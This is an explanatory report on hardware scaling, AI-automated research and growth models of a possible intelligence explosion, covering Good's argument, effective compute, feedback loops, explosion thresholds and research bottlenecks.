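# Hardware scaling and AI-driven improvement as a path to superintelligence

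## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become more capable as companies bought more computer chips, chip makers improved the chips and researchers found better ways to use them. Since the 1960s, some scientists and philosophers have argued that AI will eventually take over this work. AI systems would write better AI software and design better chips, and robots would build the factories that make the chips and the power stations that supply their electricity. Each round of improvements would produce more capable machines, which would then carry out the next round. The strongest version of the claim is that this continues until machines far exceed human intelligence and do the industrial work that people do now.

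The claim combines five statements, some of which could be true without the others. The first is that computing hardware keeps growing, and the second is that more computing power gives more capable AI. Both could hold with people doing all the work. The third is that AI improves software and chips. The fourth is that AI and robots build the hardware, which does not follow from the third, because an AI system might design an excellent chip while human workers still built every factory. The fifth is that the gains compound, so that each round makes the next one faster or larger.

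Most of the dispute is about whether AI improvements compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from better AI into AI research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the feedback is stronger, and fades if it is weaker. Rapid progress alone is therefore weak evidence of compounding, because productive human researchers can cause it too. In the paper's model, a system can become self-amplifying some time before anyone sees it speed up.

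### Good's argument

The statistician Irving John Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

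The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the step missing here in *The Singularity* (2010). If people design the first ultraintelligent machine, then it is one of the machines people can design. It can design a machine better than any that people can, and so one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to each one after that, provided that each machine uses its ability and that no war, ban or other disruption stops it.

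This yields a series of ever better machines, but not necessarily an explosion, because the steps may shrink. Good assumed what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The series never ends, but no machine in it is more than about 21% better than the starting point. With a steady 10% gain per generation, the 25th machine is more than ten times better. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has a ceiling, or because more intelligent systems turn out not to be better designers.

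Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still found the thesis plausible. He observed that small differences in people's design ability seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, produced the computer, while the average person produces nothing comparable. The philosopher David Thorstad finds this support too brief. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* contrasts Chalmers's observation with the history of computer hardware. The best circuits held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

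Both points are weak, because the Turing example is a single anecdote and the transistor comparison requires a scale of machine intelligence that researchers have never agreed on. Measuring how much progress each additional unit of research produces would settle the matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) draw the same lesson in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their formal models, Good's intelligence explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of an essential input.

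### Compute and effective compute

Good's argument is about design, but turning a design into a working AI system requires computing power, usually called compute. Engineers count compute in arithmetic operations. A convenient unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 AI chip.

Companies use training compute to build a model, by adjusting its internal numbers over vast amounts of data, and inference compute to run the model afterwards. More training compute can produce a more capable model, while more inference compute lets a company run more copies of the model it already has. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare running more copies to enlarging a pool of researchers.

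Software efficiency is how much capability, or how many working copies of a model, a fixed amount of compute yields. Cunningham and colleagues report that training a model to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, took 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019. This is an improvement of roughly 2.5 times a year. The figure is for one small, old model, and the gain for the largest models may differ.

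Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, offer round numbers for its yearly growth, which are easy to follow with an imaginary company that owns 1,000 chips:

- Chips improve, so that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute. The same budget now buys the power of 1,500 old chips.
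- The company spends 2.5 times as much, which brings it to 3,750.
- Its algorithms become three times as efficient. It can now do what would have taken 11,250 of the old chips with the old algorithms.

Genewein and colleagues round this down to a tenfold gain per year. They also cite an estimate that puts the efficiency gain in recent models at six instead of three. With that figure, the company would end the year at 22,500.

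Ability does not rise in proportion to effective compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that in recent years it took about 1,000 times more effective compute to produce a jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, such a jump comes every three years. For the time between jumps to keep shrinking, effective compute would have to grow by a larger multiple each year.

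### Three loops and their delays

AI could raise effective compute by several routes, and Davidson and colleagues sort them into three feedback loops.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods of later AI. All of this happens on computers. The main delay is the time it takes to train a new leading model, which the authors estimated in March 2025 at about three months. Improvements that adjust an already trained model take much less time.

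In the chip technology loop, AI improves the design of the chips that later AI runs on. AI would do the research now done by engineers at Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The same number of factories would then produce better chips. A factory can begin printing a new design within weeks, but the new chips have little effect until there are many of them. Davidson and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's sales growth that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. A better ASML machine takes longer to have any effect, since someone must first build and install it.

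In the chip production loop, robots would increase the number of chips by mining and transporting raw materials and by building and operating chip factories. The additional chips would train and run AI that designs better robots. This loop is the slowest because a chip factory takes years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the loops in that order. AI companies can record their own programmers' work and train on it. Specialists at other firms hold much of the knowledge of chip making and pass it from master to apprentice, and testing a new process requires physical experiments. Automating production requires advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly. The predicted order is for full automation. AI can assist a chip engineer long before it can replace a programmer, and the delays may shrink as AI improves.

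The authors derive three kinds of intelligence explosion from the loops. In a software intelligence explosion, the software loop alone is enough to drive rapid progress. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chips, and a full-stack explosion needs both better chips and AI-driven growth in the number of chips. The software kind could be the most sudden, and the full-stack kind would probably be the least. If the software loop stalls, the other two kinds remain possible, but they would happen later and require far more construction.

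The authors put the chance that progress would keep accelerating after full automation at about 50% for software alone, 75% with chip technology added and 90% with all three loops. These are judgements, informed by past returns on research, about whether doubling the input to a loop more than doubles its output. They leave out regulation and conflict.

### Kinds of growth

The time each doubling takes shows whether rounds compound. Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same amount every year, and exponential when it gains the same percentage. In super-exponential growth, the percentage keeps rising. In the table, each kind of growth starts at size 1 and first doubles after 24 months.

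| Growth | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Total, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 360 |
| Exponential | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 96 |
| Super-exponential, doubling times of 24 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 | 24 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 50 |
| Super-exponential, each doubling time half the last | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 45 |

The two super-exponential rows look similar at first but differ later. In the lower row, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the total time never passes 48 months, however many doublings one adds, and the quantity reaches infinity four years after the start. Mathematicians call this point a finite-time singularity, and in practice it marks where the model must stop applying. In the upper row, the doublings also keep getting faster, but their total time grows without limit, so the quantity is finite on every date.

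The halving pattern comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985. If AI researchers do the work of doubling computer speeds, each doubling makes them run twice as fast, so they finish the next one in half the time. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that it is logically independent of Good's argument, since a machine can become faster without becoming more intelligent. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the singularity to generation time, the time one full turn of an improvement loop takes. Growth can be super-exponential without reaching infinity, which it does only if generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

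Ord adds two cautions. First, progress can be very fast without accelerating. If AI made research ten times faster and then helped no further, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before, but the shape of the curve would not change. Second, that shape depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players, but because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially.

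### Superintelligence and industrial labour

Good compared his machine with individual people. Chalmers defined superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which is hard to test. Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with organisations instead. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would finish sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time. It would do so in virtually every field, which excludes a program like AlphaGo that is superhuman at one game. In this report, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans, or large organisations of them, in nearly all intellectual work.

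Industrial labour is the work of extracting and moving materials, building factories and power plants, and running and maintaining them. It includes installing the machine that prints a chip, but not designing the chip. A superintelligence without capable robots would still depend on people for all of this work. Robots could also take over much of the work in a factory without any machine being superintelligent.

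### Recursive self-improvement

Writers on this subject often call the whole process recursive self-improvement, but they mean very different things by it. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions of this and related terms from Good onwards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some people, including Elon Musk, apply the phrase to any feedback from AI into better AI, while others use it only for super-exponential growth or for full autonomy. The Axios news column *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used it for AI that helps speed up AI research. A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved it for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and added, "We are not there yet." Jack Clark, who co-wrote that essay, has distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs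 its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become steadily more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term for this reason. Ord uses it for everything from slight assistance to full automation, even where the gains soon fizzle out. This report uses Ord's broad meaning. Recursive self-improvement in that sense has already begun, but that doesn't settle whether AI could continue the work without people or whether progress will accelerate.

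## Growth models of AI that improves software and chips

Growth models offer a quantitative way to study whether gains compound, a question Good's argument left open. Each model relates the level of a technology to how fast it improves. Researchers use these models to work out how strong the feedback from AI would have to be to outweigh the rising difficulty of research.

### The simplest feedback equation

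Let S stand for software efficiency, and dS/dt for the speed at which S rises. Suppose this speed depends on nothing but S itself:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Here β measures diminishing returns. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, S^(−β). If β is above zero, this rate falls as the technology advances, so S keeps rising forever but each doubling takes longer than the last. If β is zero, the rate is constant and S grows exponentially. If β is below zero, each improvement makes the next one easier, so the rate keeps rising and S reaches infinity in a finite time.

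Each case in the table starts at S = 1. One unit of time is how long S would take to double if it kept growing at its initial speed.

| β | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 1.5 | Time 1.9 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 400 | infinite |

The equation has no term for researchers, so β combines everything that helps or hinders progress. A model with separate terms for researchers and the difficulty of their work can be used to study what changes when AI replaces the researchers.

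### AI as research labour

The economist Charles Jones published the standard research equation in 1995. It adds the amount of research labour, L:

dS/dt = L^λ × S^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) represents the penalty for working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed.

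With human researchers, β is normally above zero. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required increasing research effort. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, the technology's growth rate settles at λ/β per cent. This ratio is the return to research. Some writers call it r, but *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses r for the baseline productivity of research, so writing λ/β is clearer.

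Now let AI do all the research. The amount of AI labour is then effective compute, so L = C × S, where C is the amount of physical compute. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dS/dt = C^λ × S^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate is now proportional to S^(λ−β). Better software adds AI labour, which raises the growth rate with strength λ, but it also leaves harder problems to solve, which lowers the growth rate with strength β. Growth accelerates when λ is greater than β, even though β is above zero. This could not happen with human researchers alone, because better software does not create more of them.

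Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 24 months, infinitely many doublings take about 15 years in total. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Solomonoff's halving pattern corresponds to a λ of 1 and a β of 0.

The loop still matters when λ is below β. Suppose λ is 0.5, β is 1 and the stock of chips grows by 40% a year. Software efficiency then settles into growth of about 40% a year. With a human workforce growing at 40% a year instead, it would grow about half as fast. AI researchers would therefore double the pace of software progress without making it accelerate.

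The weakest step is L = C × S, which treats better software as a larger number of identical workers. Software progress can also make an AI system cleverer. A cleverer researcher may be worth much more than several ordinary ones, or may be held up by the same slow experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think nobody yet knows how human labour, AI capability and compute combine in research. They also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities useful elsewhere. The narrow abilities alone could speed up gains in software efficiency, with little effect on the rest of the economy.

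### Software and chips as linked fields

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, has since built a fuller model with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. Their paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), treats software and hardware as separate fields of research, where better chips speed up research on software and vice versa.

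Let β_S and β_H be the diminishing returns in software and hardware research. Let φ_S (phi) be the strength of the help that software research gets from better hardware, and φ_H the strength of the help that hardware research gets from better software. Growth in the two fields together is explosive if:

β_S × β_H < φ_S × φ_H

Software and hardware can accelerate together even if each would slow down on its own. If hardware grows by 1%, software eventually grows by φ_S/β_S per cent, and hardware then grows by φ_H/β_H times that amount. Suppose β_S is 1, β_H is 0.2 and both spillovers, φ_S and φ_H, are 0.5. Software then grows by 0.5%, which raises hardware by 1.25%. This is more than the original 1%, so the next round starts from a larger gain.

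AI creates these spillovers because the same AI labour can work in both fields, and both better software and better chips increase it. Suppose AI does a share f_S of the tasks in software research and a share f_H of those in hardware research. Each field then gets help of strength f_S or f_H from the other, and help of the same strength from its own progress, which offsets part of its diminishing returns. The spillover condition becomes:

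(β_S − f_S) × (β_H − f_H) < f_S × f_H

Multiplying this out simplifies it to f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1. Each term on the left is the share of a field's research that AI does, divided by how quickly that research gets harder.

### The economic loop

AI labour also grows when people build more machines, even if neither the chips nor the software improves. In the model, AI workers raise economic output, part of that output pays for more machines, and those machines run more AI workers. This corresponds to the chip production loop, although the model represents it as investment and leaves out mines, factories and robots. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies already have a similar loop, since they use their revenue to buy more chips.

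In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) consider an economy in which machines can do all production work. The number of machines that one machine can build in a year then determines the growth rate. Output grows exponentially if that number stays constant, even without new technology, and super-exponentially if technical progress keeps raising it.

Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about preferences, people would not cut saving and investment enough as they became richer to stop the acceleration, because the return on investment rises too. But if a natural resource in fixed supply, such as land, accounts for 5% of the value of production, output returns to exponential growth, though at about 20 times the growth rate of technology, compared with about 1.5 times today.

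According to their review, automating research alone has a less certain effect, because the research may still get harder too quickly or may not divide well among many machines. Whether research or production matters more therefore depends on how fast returns diminish in each field. Davidson and Halperin's group put both research and production into one formula.

### The condition for an explosion

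Their model has four sectors: the production of goods and services, software research, hardware research, and research on all other technology. Growth is explosive if:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

The symbols have these meanings:

- f_Y is the share of workers' tasks that AI does in producing goods and services.
- f_S, f_H and f_A are the shares that AI does in software research, hardware research and general research.
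- β_S, β_H and β_A are the diminishing returns in those three fields of research.
- α (alpha) is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and buildings, so 1−α is the share that goes to labour.

There is no λ in the formula, because 1/β does the work of λ/β.

The left-hand side is the total percentage increase in AI labour that results from an initial 1% increase. Research effort in software rises by f_S per cent, so software efficiency rises by f_S/β_S per cent, and hardware works in the same way. AI labour in production raises output, and investment then raises the number of machines by f_Y per cent. General research makes the whole economy more productive, and some of the extra output is invested in more machines. Because those machines raise output again, the model divides the effect of general research by the labour share, 1−α. If the total exceeds 1%,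 the growth of AI labour accelerates.

Davidson and colleagues used historical records of research effort and progress to set β_S at about 1, β_H at 0.2 and β_A at 3.1. If research effort grows by 1% a year, these values imply yearly growth of about 1% in software efficiency, 5% in hardware efficiency and 0.3% in general technology. The table shows several cases with α set at one third, a conventional value. Rounding affects the last digit.

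| Tasks that AI does | Production | Software | Hardware | General research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of hardware research | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 17% of software and hardware research | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 13.4% in every sector | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| All software research | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All production | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All general research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
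| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.32 |

Automating a fifth of hardware research is enough to reach the threshold, and so is automating about 13% of the tasks in every sector. Automating all software research only just reaches the threshold, at which growth is exponential but does not accelerate. A small contribution from any other sector would push growth past the threshold. If β_S were slightly above 1, automating all software research would not reach it.

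Hardware research carries the most weight because its β is so low. Chips have improved much faster than research effort has grown, so the formula multiplies each automated task in hardware research by five. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the effect of automating a hardware research task at about ten times that of automating a task in the production of final goods. With the values used here, the effect is five times that of automating a production task and ten times that of automating a general research task.

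The low thresholds therefore depend heavily on the value of β_H. If it were 1, returns to hardware research would diminish as quickly as returns to software research, and each hardware task would contribute four fifths less. To reach the threshold, AI would then have to do either half of all software and hardware research or about 29% of the tasks in every sector. Returns could diminish this quickly if chips approached a physical limit, even if the historical value of β_H was correct.

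AI can raise growth considerably before the sum reaches 1. If the sum is 0.5, an extra 1% of growth in AI labour produces a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, so the total approaches twice the original gain. At 0.9, the total approaches ten times the original gain, and at 1 it has no limit. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8% of tasks throughout the economy would double the long-run growth rate of output, and that automating 13% would make growth explosive.

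Automating 13% of tasks means that AI does those tasks without people, and that companies can use as much AI labour as they can pay for. The model also assumes that abundant AI work can make up for scarce human work in the remaining tasks. If it can't, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important but find that AI could still produce explosive growth if it took over new tasks quickly enough.

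### What a singularity in six years means

Davidson and colleagues simulated how quickly an explosion might unfold, based on recent trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector (the last case in the table), and a singularity occurs within six years.

The six years start when software research is fully automated, and the simulation does not predict when that will happen. It also leaves out the bottlenecks just described. The paper presents the simulation as an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation, so the result follows from the assumptions and is not a forecast.

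The date of the singularity depends heavily on how far growth is above the threshold. If a technology S starts out growing by 30% a year, and its growth rate rises in proportion to S^b, where b is the amount by which feedback exceeds diminishing returns, the singularity arrives after 1/(0.3 × b) years. That is about 7 years if b is 0.5, and 67 years if b is 0.05. Davidson and colleagues likewise warn that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity. Knowing that growth is explosive in the mathematical sense is therefore of little use for planning without an estimate of b.

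The years before the predicted singularity still matter, even though nothing real becomes infinite. With b at 0.5, the technology takes about 4.6 years to improve tenfold and another 1.4 years to reach a hundredfold improvement. The rest of the growth, from a hundredfold to infinity, takes only eight months. A physical limit at a hundred times the starting level would remove the singularity but leave the first six years unchanged.

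The equations also assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that super-exponential growth would probably end once the time between AI generations could not get any shorter.

### Epoch AI's model of the economy

The research organisation Epoch AI built a larger model, *GATE* (2025), to simulate the economy as AI takes over human tasks. Investment buys chips and pays for research, which together determine the amount of effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks and the economy can run more AI workers. Their work raises output, and some of that output goes back into chips and research.

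In the model, hardware and software follow versions of Jones's equation that use research spending instead of the number of researchers, so AI speeds up research by making the economy richer. Better software immediately makes every existing chip more useful, while a better chip design only helps once someone has bought the new chips.

*GATE* includes more constraints on growth than the four-sector formula. Hardware and software efficiency have maximum values, chips wear out, and the cost of adding chips rises steeply when companies add them quickly. Users can change these settings, as well as how much compute AI needs to do all human tasks. The model calculates how an imaginary planner would divide output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time.

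*GATE* leaves out AI's effect on research outside hardware and software, which is f_A in the formula above. Epoch AI says it left this out because including it would often lead to growth that reaches infinity, and the planner's calculation can't handle unlimited consumption. It warns that the omission may make the results too conservative. A *GATE* simulation without a singularity is weak evidence against one, because the model excludes one of the routes to it.

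### The recursive reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* expresses its comparison of feedback with rising difficulty as one number, the recursive reproduction number, R. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other, and R has the same threshold of 1:

R = χ × a / h

The gain, a, is how much a small increase in AI capability could raise research productivity. A fraction χ (chi) of that gain survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. The hardening rate, h, is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. The paper uses σ for this rate, but this report uses h because economists use σ for how easily one input can replace another.

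The fraction χ does not measure how autonomous the AI is. An AI system might work entirely alone and still have little effect if most of its ideas fail in testing. A company with many human researchers could have a high χ if they efficiently check the AI's ideas and adopt the good ones.

For the software equation with AI researchers, R is λ/β, so the two approaches give the same threshold. R doesn't depend on the speed of research. A company that doubles its budget may progress faster, but this alone doesn't change R, because it speeds up the feedback and also brings harder problems sooner. Delay doesn't change the threshold either, but it limits how fast improvements can multiply.

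The main difference from the earlier formulas is that R can change as AI advances. The paper assumes that each approach to AI has a limit, and that h rises without bound as capability nears that limit. R must therefore eventually fall below 1, which ends the self-amplifying period. A new approach could raise the limit and start another such period. Progress might therefore come in several bursts, whereas a fixed β below λ leads to a single acceleration that never ends.

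In the paper's simulations, human-level AI is halfway to the limit and superintelligence is 80% of the way. Without feedback, the step from one to the other takes 72 years. Weak feedback, with R below 1 throughout, shortens it to 53 years, and the strongest feedback tested shortens it to less than half a year. No measurements support these values of a, so the simulations can't be used to predict when superintelligence might arrive, but they do show that feedback too weak to sustain itself can still shorten the step considerably.

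The same approach applies to several laboratories that learn from each other. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, neither could sustain an acceleration alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1 and could sustain one together. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss feedback that passes through published research, shared software or employees who change jobs.

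### A first estimate of the software loop

Cunningham and colleagues used existing data to estimate whether the software loop had passed the threshold by 2026. They multiply three responses: how much research effort raises software efficiency, how much software efficiency raises AI capability, and how much capability raises research effort. If the product is greater than 1, the loop can keep accelerating with human labour and compute held fixed. This method avoids assuming that L = C × S.

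They estimate the first response at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests of AI models. A 2.7-fold increase in training compute has added about 6.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that an equal increase in software efficiency adds the same amount. The product then exceeds 1 if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

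Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the experience of Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Studies from early 2025 had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate was very likely too high, which would make the true gain per point even smaller.

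The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The paper also cites a 2026 estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. If efficiency rises tenfold and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is below the engineers' 9%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each additional point has been increasing.

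## Models of bottlenecks, delays and physical limits

Most of the growth models described so far assume that each doubling of AI labour speeds up research by the same factor. But research also needs compute for experiments, decisions that AI may not yet be able to make, and time for each experiment to finish. A shortage of any of these could weaken the feedback long before software or chips reach a physical limit.

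### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If AI labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more AI labour for each unit of compute. When σ is zero, the company needs the two in a fixed ratio, as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for each frame.

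Suppose research output R depends equally on AI labour, L, and on compute for experiments, E:

R = [½ L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of L × E. In the table, both inputs start at 1 and only AI labour grows. Each entry is the factor by which research output rises.

| σ | 10 times the AI labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
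| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With σ at 1, each thousandfold increase in AI labour multiplies research output by 32. With σ at 0.5, more AI labour can at most double output, and the first tenfold increase brings most of that gain. With σ near zero, extra AI labour makes almost no difference.

If compute stays the same, any value of σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research output. The ceiling is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 512 when σ is 0.9. Once output reaches the ceiling, the software loop behaves as if it had a fixed number of researchers, and diminishing returns slow it down. Better software could raise the ceiling if it let researchers learn as much from smaller experiments.

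Nobody has a reliable value of σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of such a formula to data from four AI companies and got divergent results. The value matters because experiments use much of the available compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and only 10% on the final training of its models.

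### Weak links

The same reasoning applies to the tasks that make up an economy. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower sectors, such as many services, expand. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) applies this to AI and argues that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". For example, if software makes up 2% of an economy and σ between software and everything else is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2% richer.

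Jones and Tonetti (2026) tested this idea against American economic history in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They found that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation has therefore helped mainly by giving more tasks to machines that keep improving quickly. This accounts for around half of past economic growth, according to Markus' Academy's summary of their work, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

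Simulations of economic growth give very different results depending on how fast automation proceeds. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes a result in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. In the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, considers even this too slow and predicts growth of at least 30% by then, expecting automation to happen earlier. Weak links are compatible with all of these outcomes, so the disagreement is largely about the speed of automation.

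Research also has weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that growth will accelerate only after automation removes the vast majority of these weak links.

### Automating the remaining tasks

As AI labour accumulates on the tasks it can already do, extra AI workers add less to research output and the feedback weakens. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening". In the example with σ at 0.5, adding 1% to AI labour at first raises research output by 0.5%. After AI labour has grown tenfold, another 1% adds only 0.09%, and after a thousandfold increase it adds 0.001%.

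Davidson and colleagues think that fast enough automation can still produce explosive growth, because AI taking over new tasks would give the additional AI labour useful work and let people concentrate on the remaining tasks.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how fast progress needs to be in AI research with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of people. He separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. The standard equation merges the two, which implies that some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

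Making AI more efficient can raise research output only so far if people must still do some of the tasks. If they must do a share s of them, even unlimited AI labour can raise output to at most (1/s)^(1/(1−σ)) times what the same people would achieve without AI, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.5, the limit is 4 times if AI can do half the tasks, 100 times if it can do 90% and 10,000 times if it can do 99%.

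Another reason capability alone is not enough is that an AI system that can do more tasks, but no more work in total, only spreads the same chips across more tasks. Progress can therefore keep accelerating only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the efficiency of AI labour and the ceiling set by the tasks still done by humans.

Tadepalli estimates the two returns from recent data. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60%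 of the remaining work. With σ at 0.61, the capability return is 3.45.

This is a strong answer to the weak-link argument as it applies to research tasks. Even with σ at zero, his other central values would give a capability return of about 1.35. But the calculation assumes that the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking at a steady rate, and that difficulty for AI rises regularly with task length. If AI could never do some essential part of research, the ceiling would eventually stop rising.

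The efficiency estimate is much less certain because published figures for efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. The return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, 85% produced an explosion, compared with none of the slowest fifth. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the ranges reflect noisy data about the past.

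The model covers the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute used for experiments or training, so it doesn't show whether a shortage of either kind would stop the loop.

### Ways an acceleration could fizzle

Cunningham and colleagues discuss those two shortages and several other reasons why an acceleration might start and then stop. In a METR note about the paper, two of its authors write that they do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, but their assessments of the individual bottlenecks differ.

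They count the need for experiments among the best evidence against an acceleration, because extra AI researchers may need extra compute to test their ideas. They also consider existing estimates of this effect inconclusive. AI might lack what researchers call taste, the judgement about which ideas are worth testing. It would then be unable to do the whole research process, and human labour would be the scarce input.

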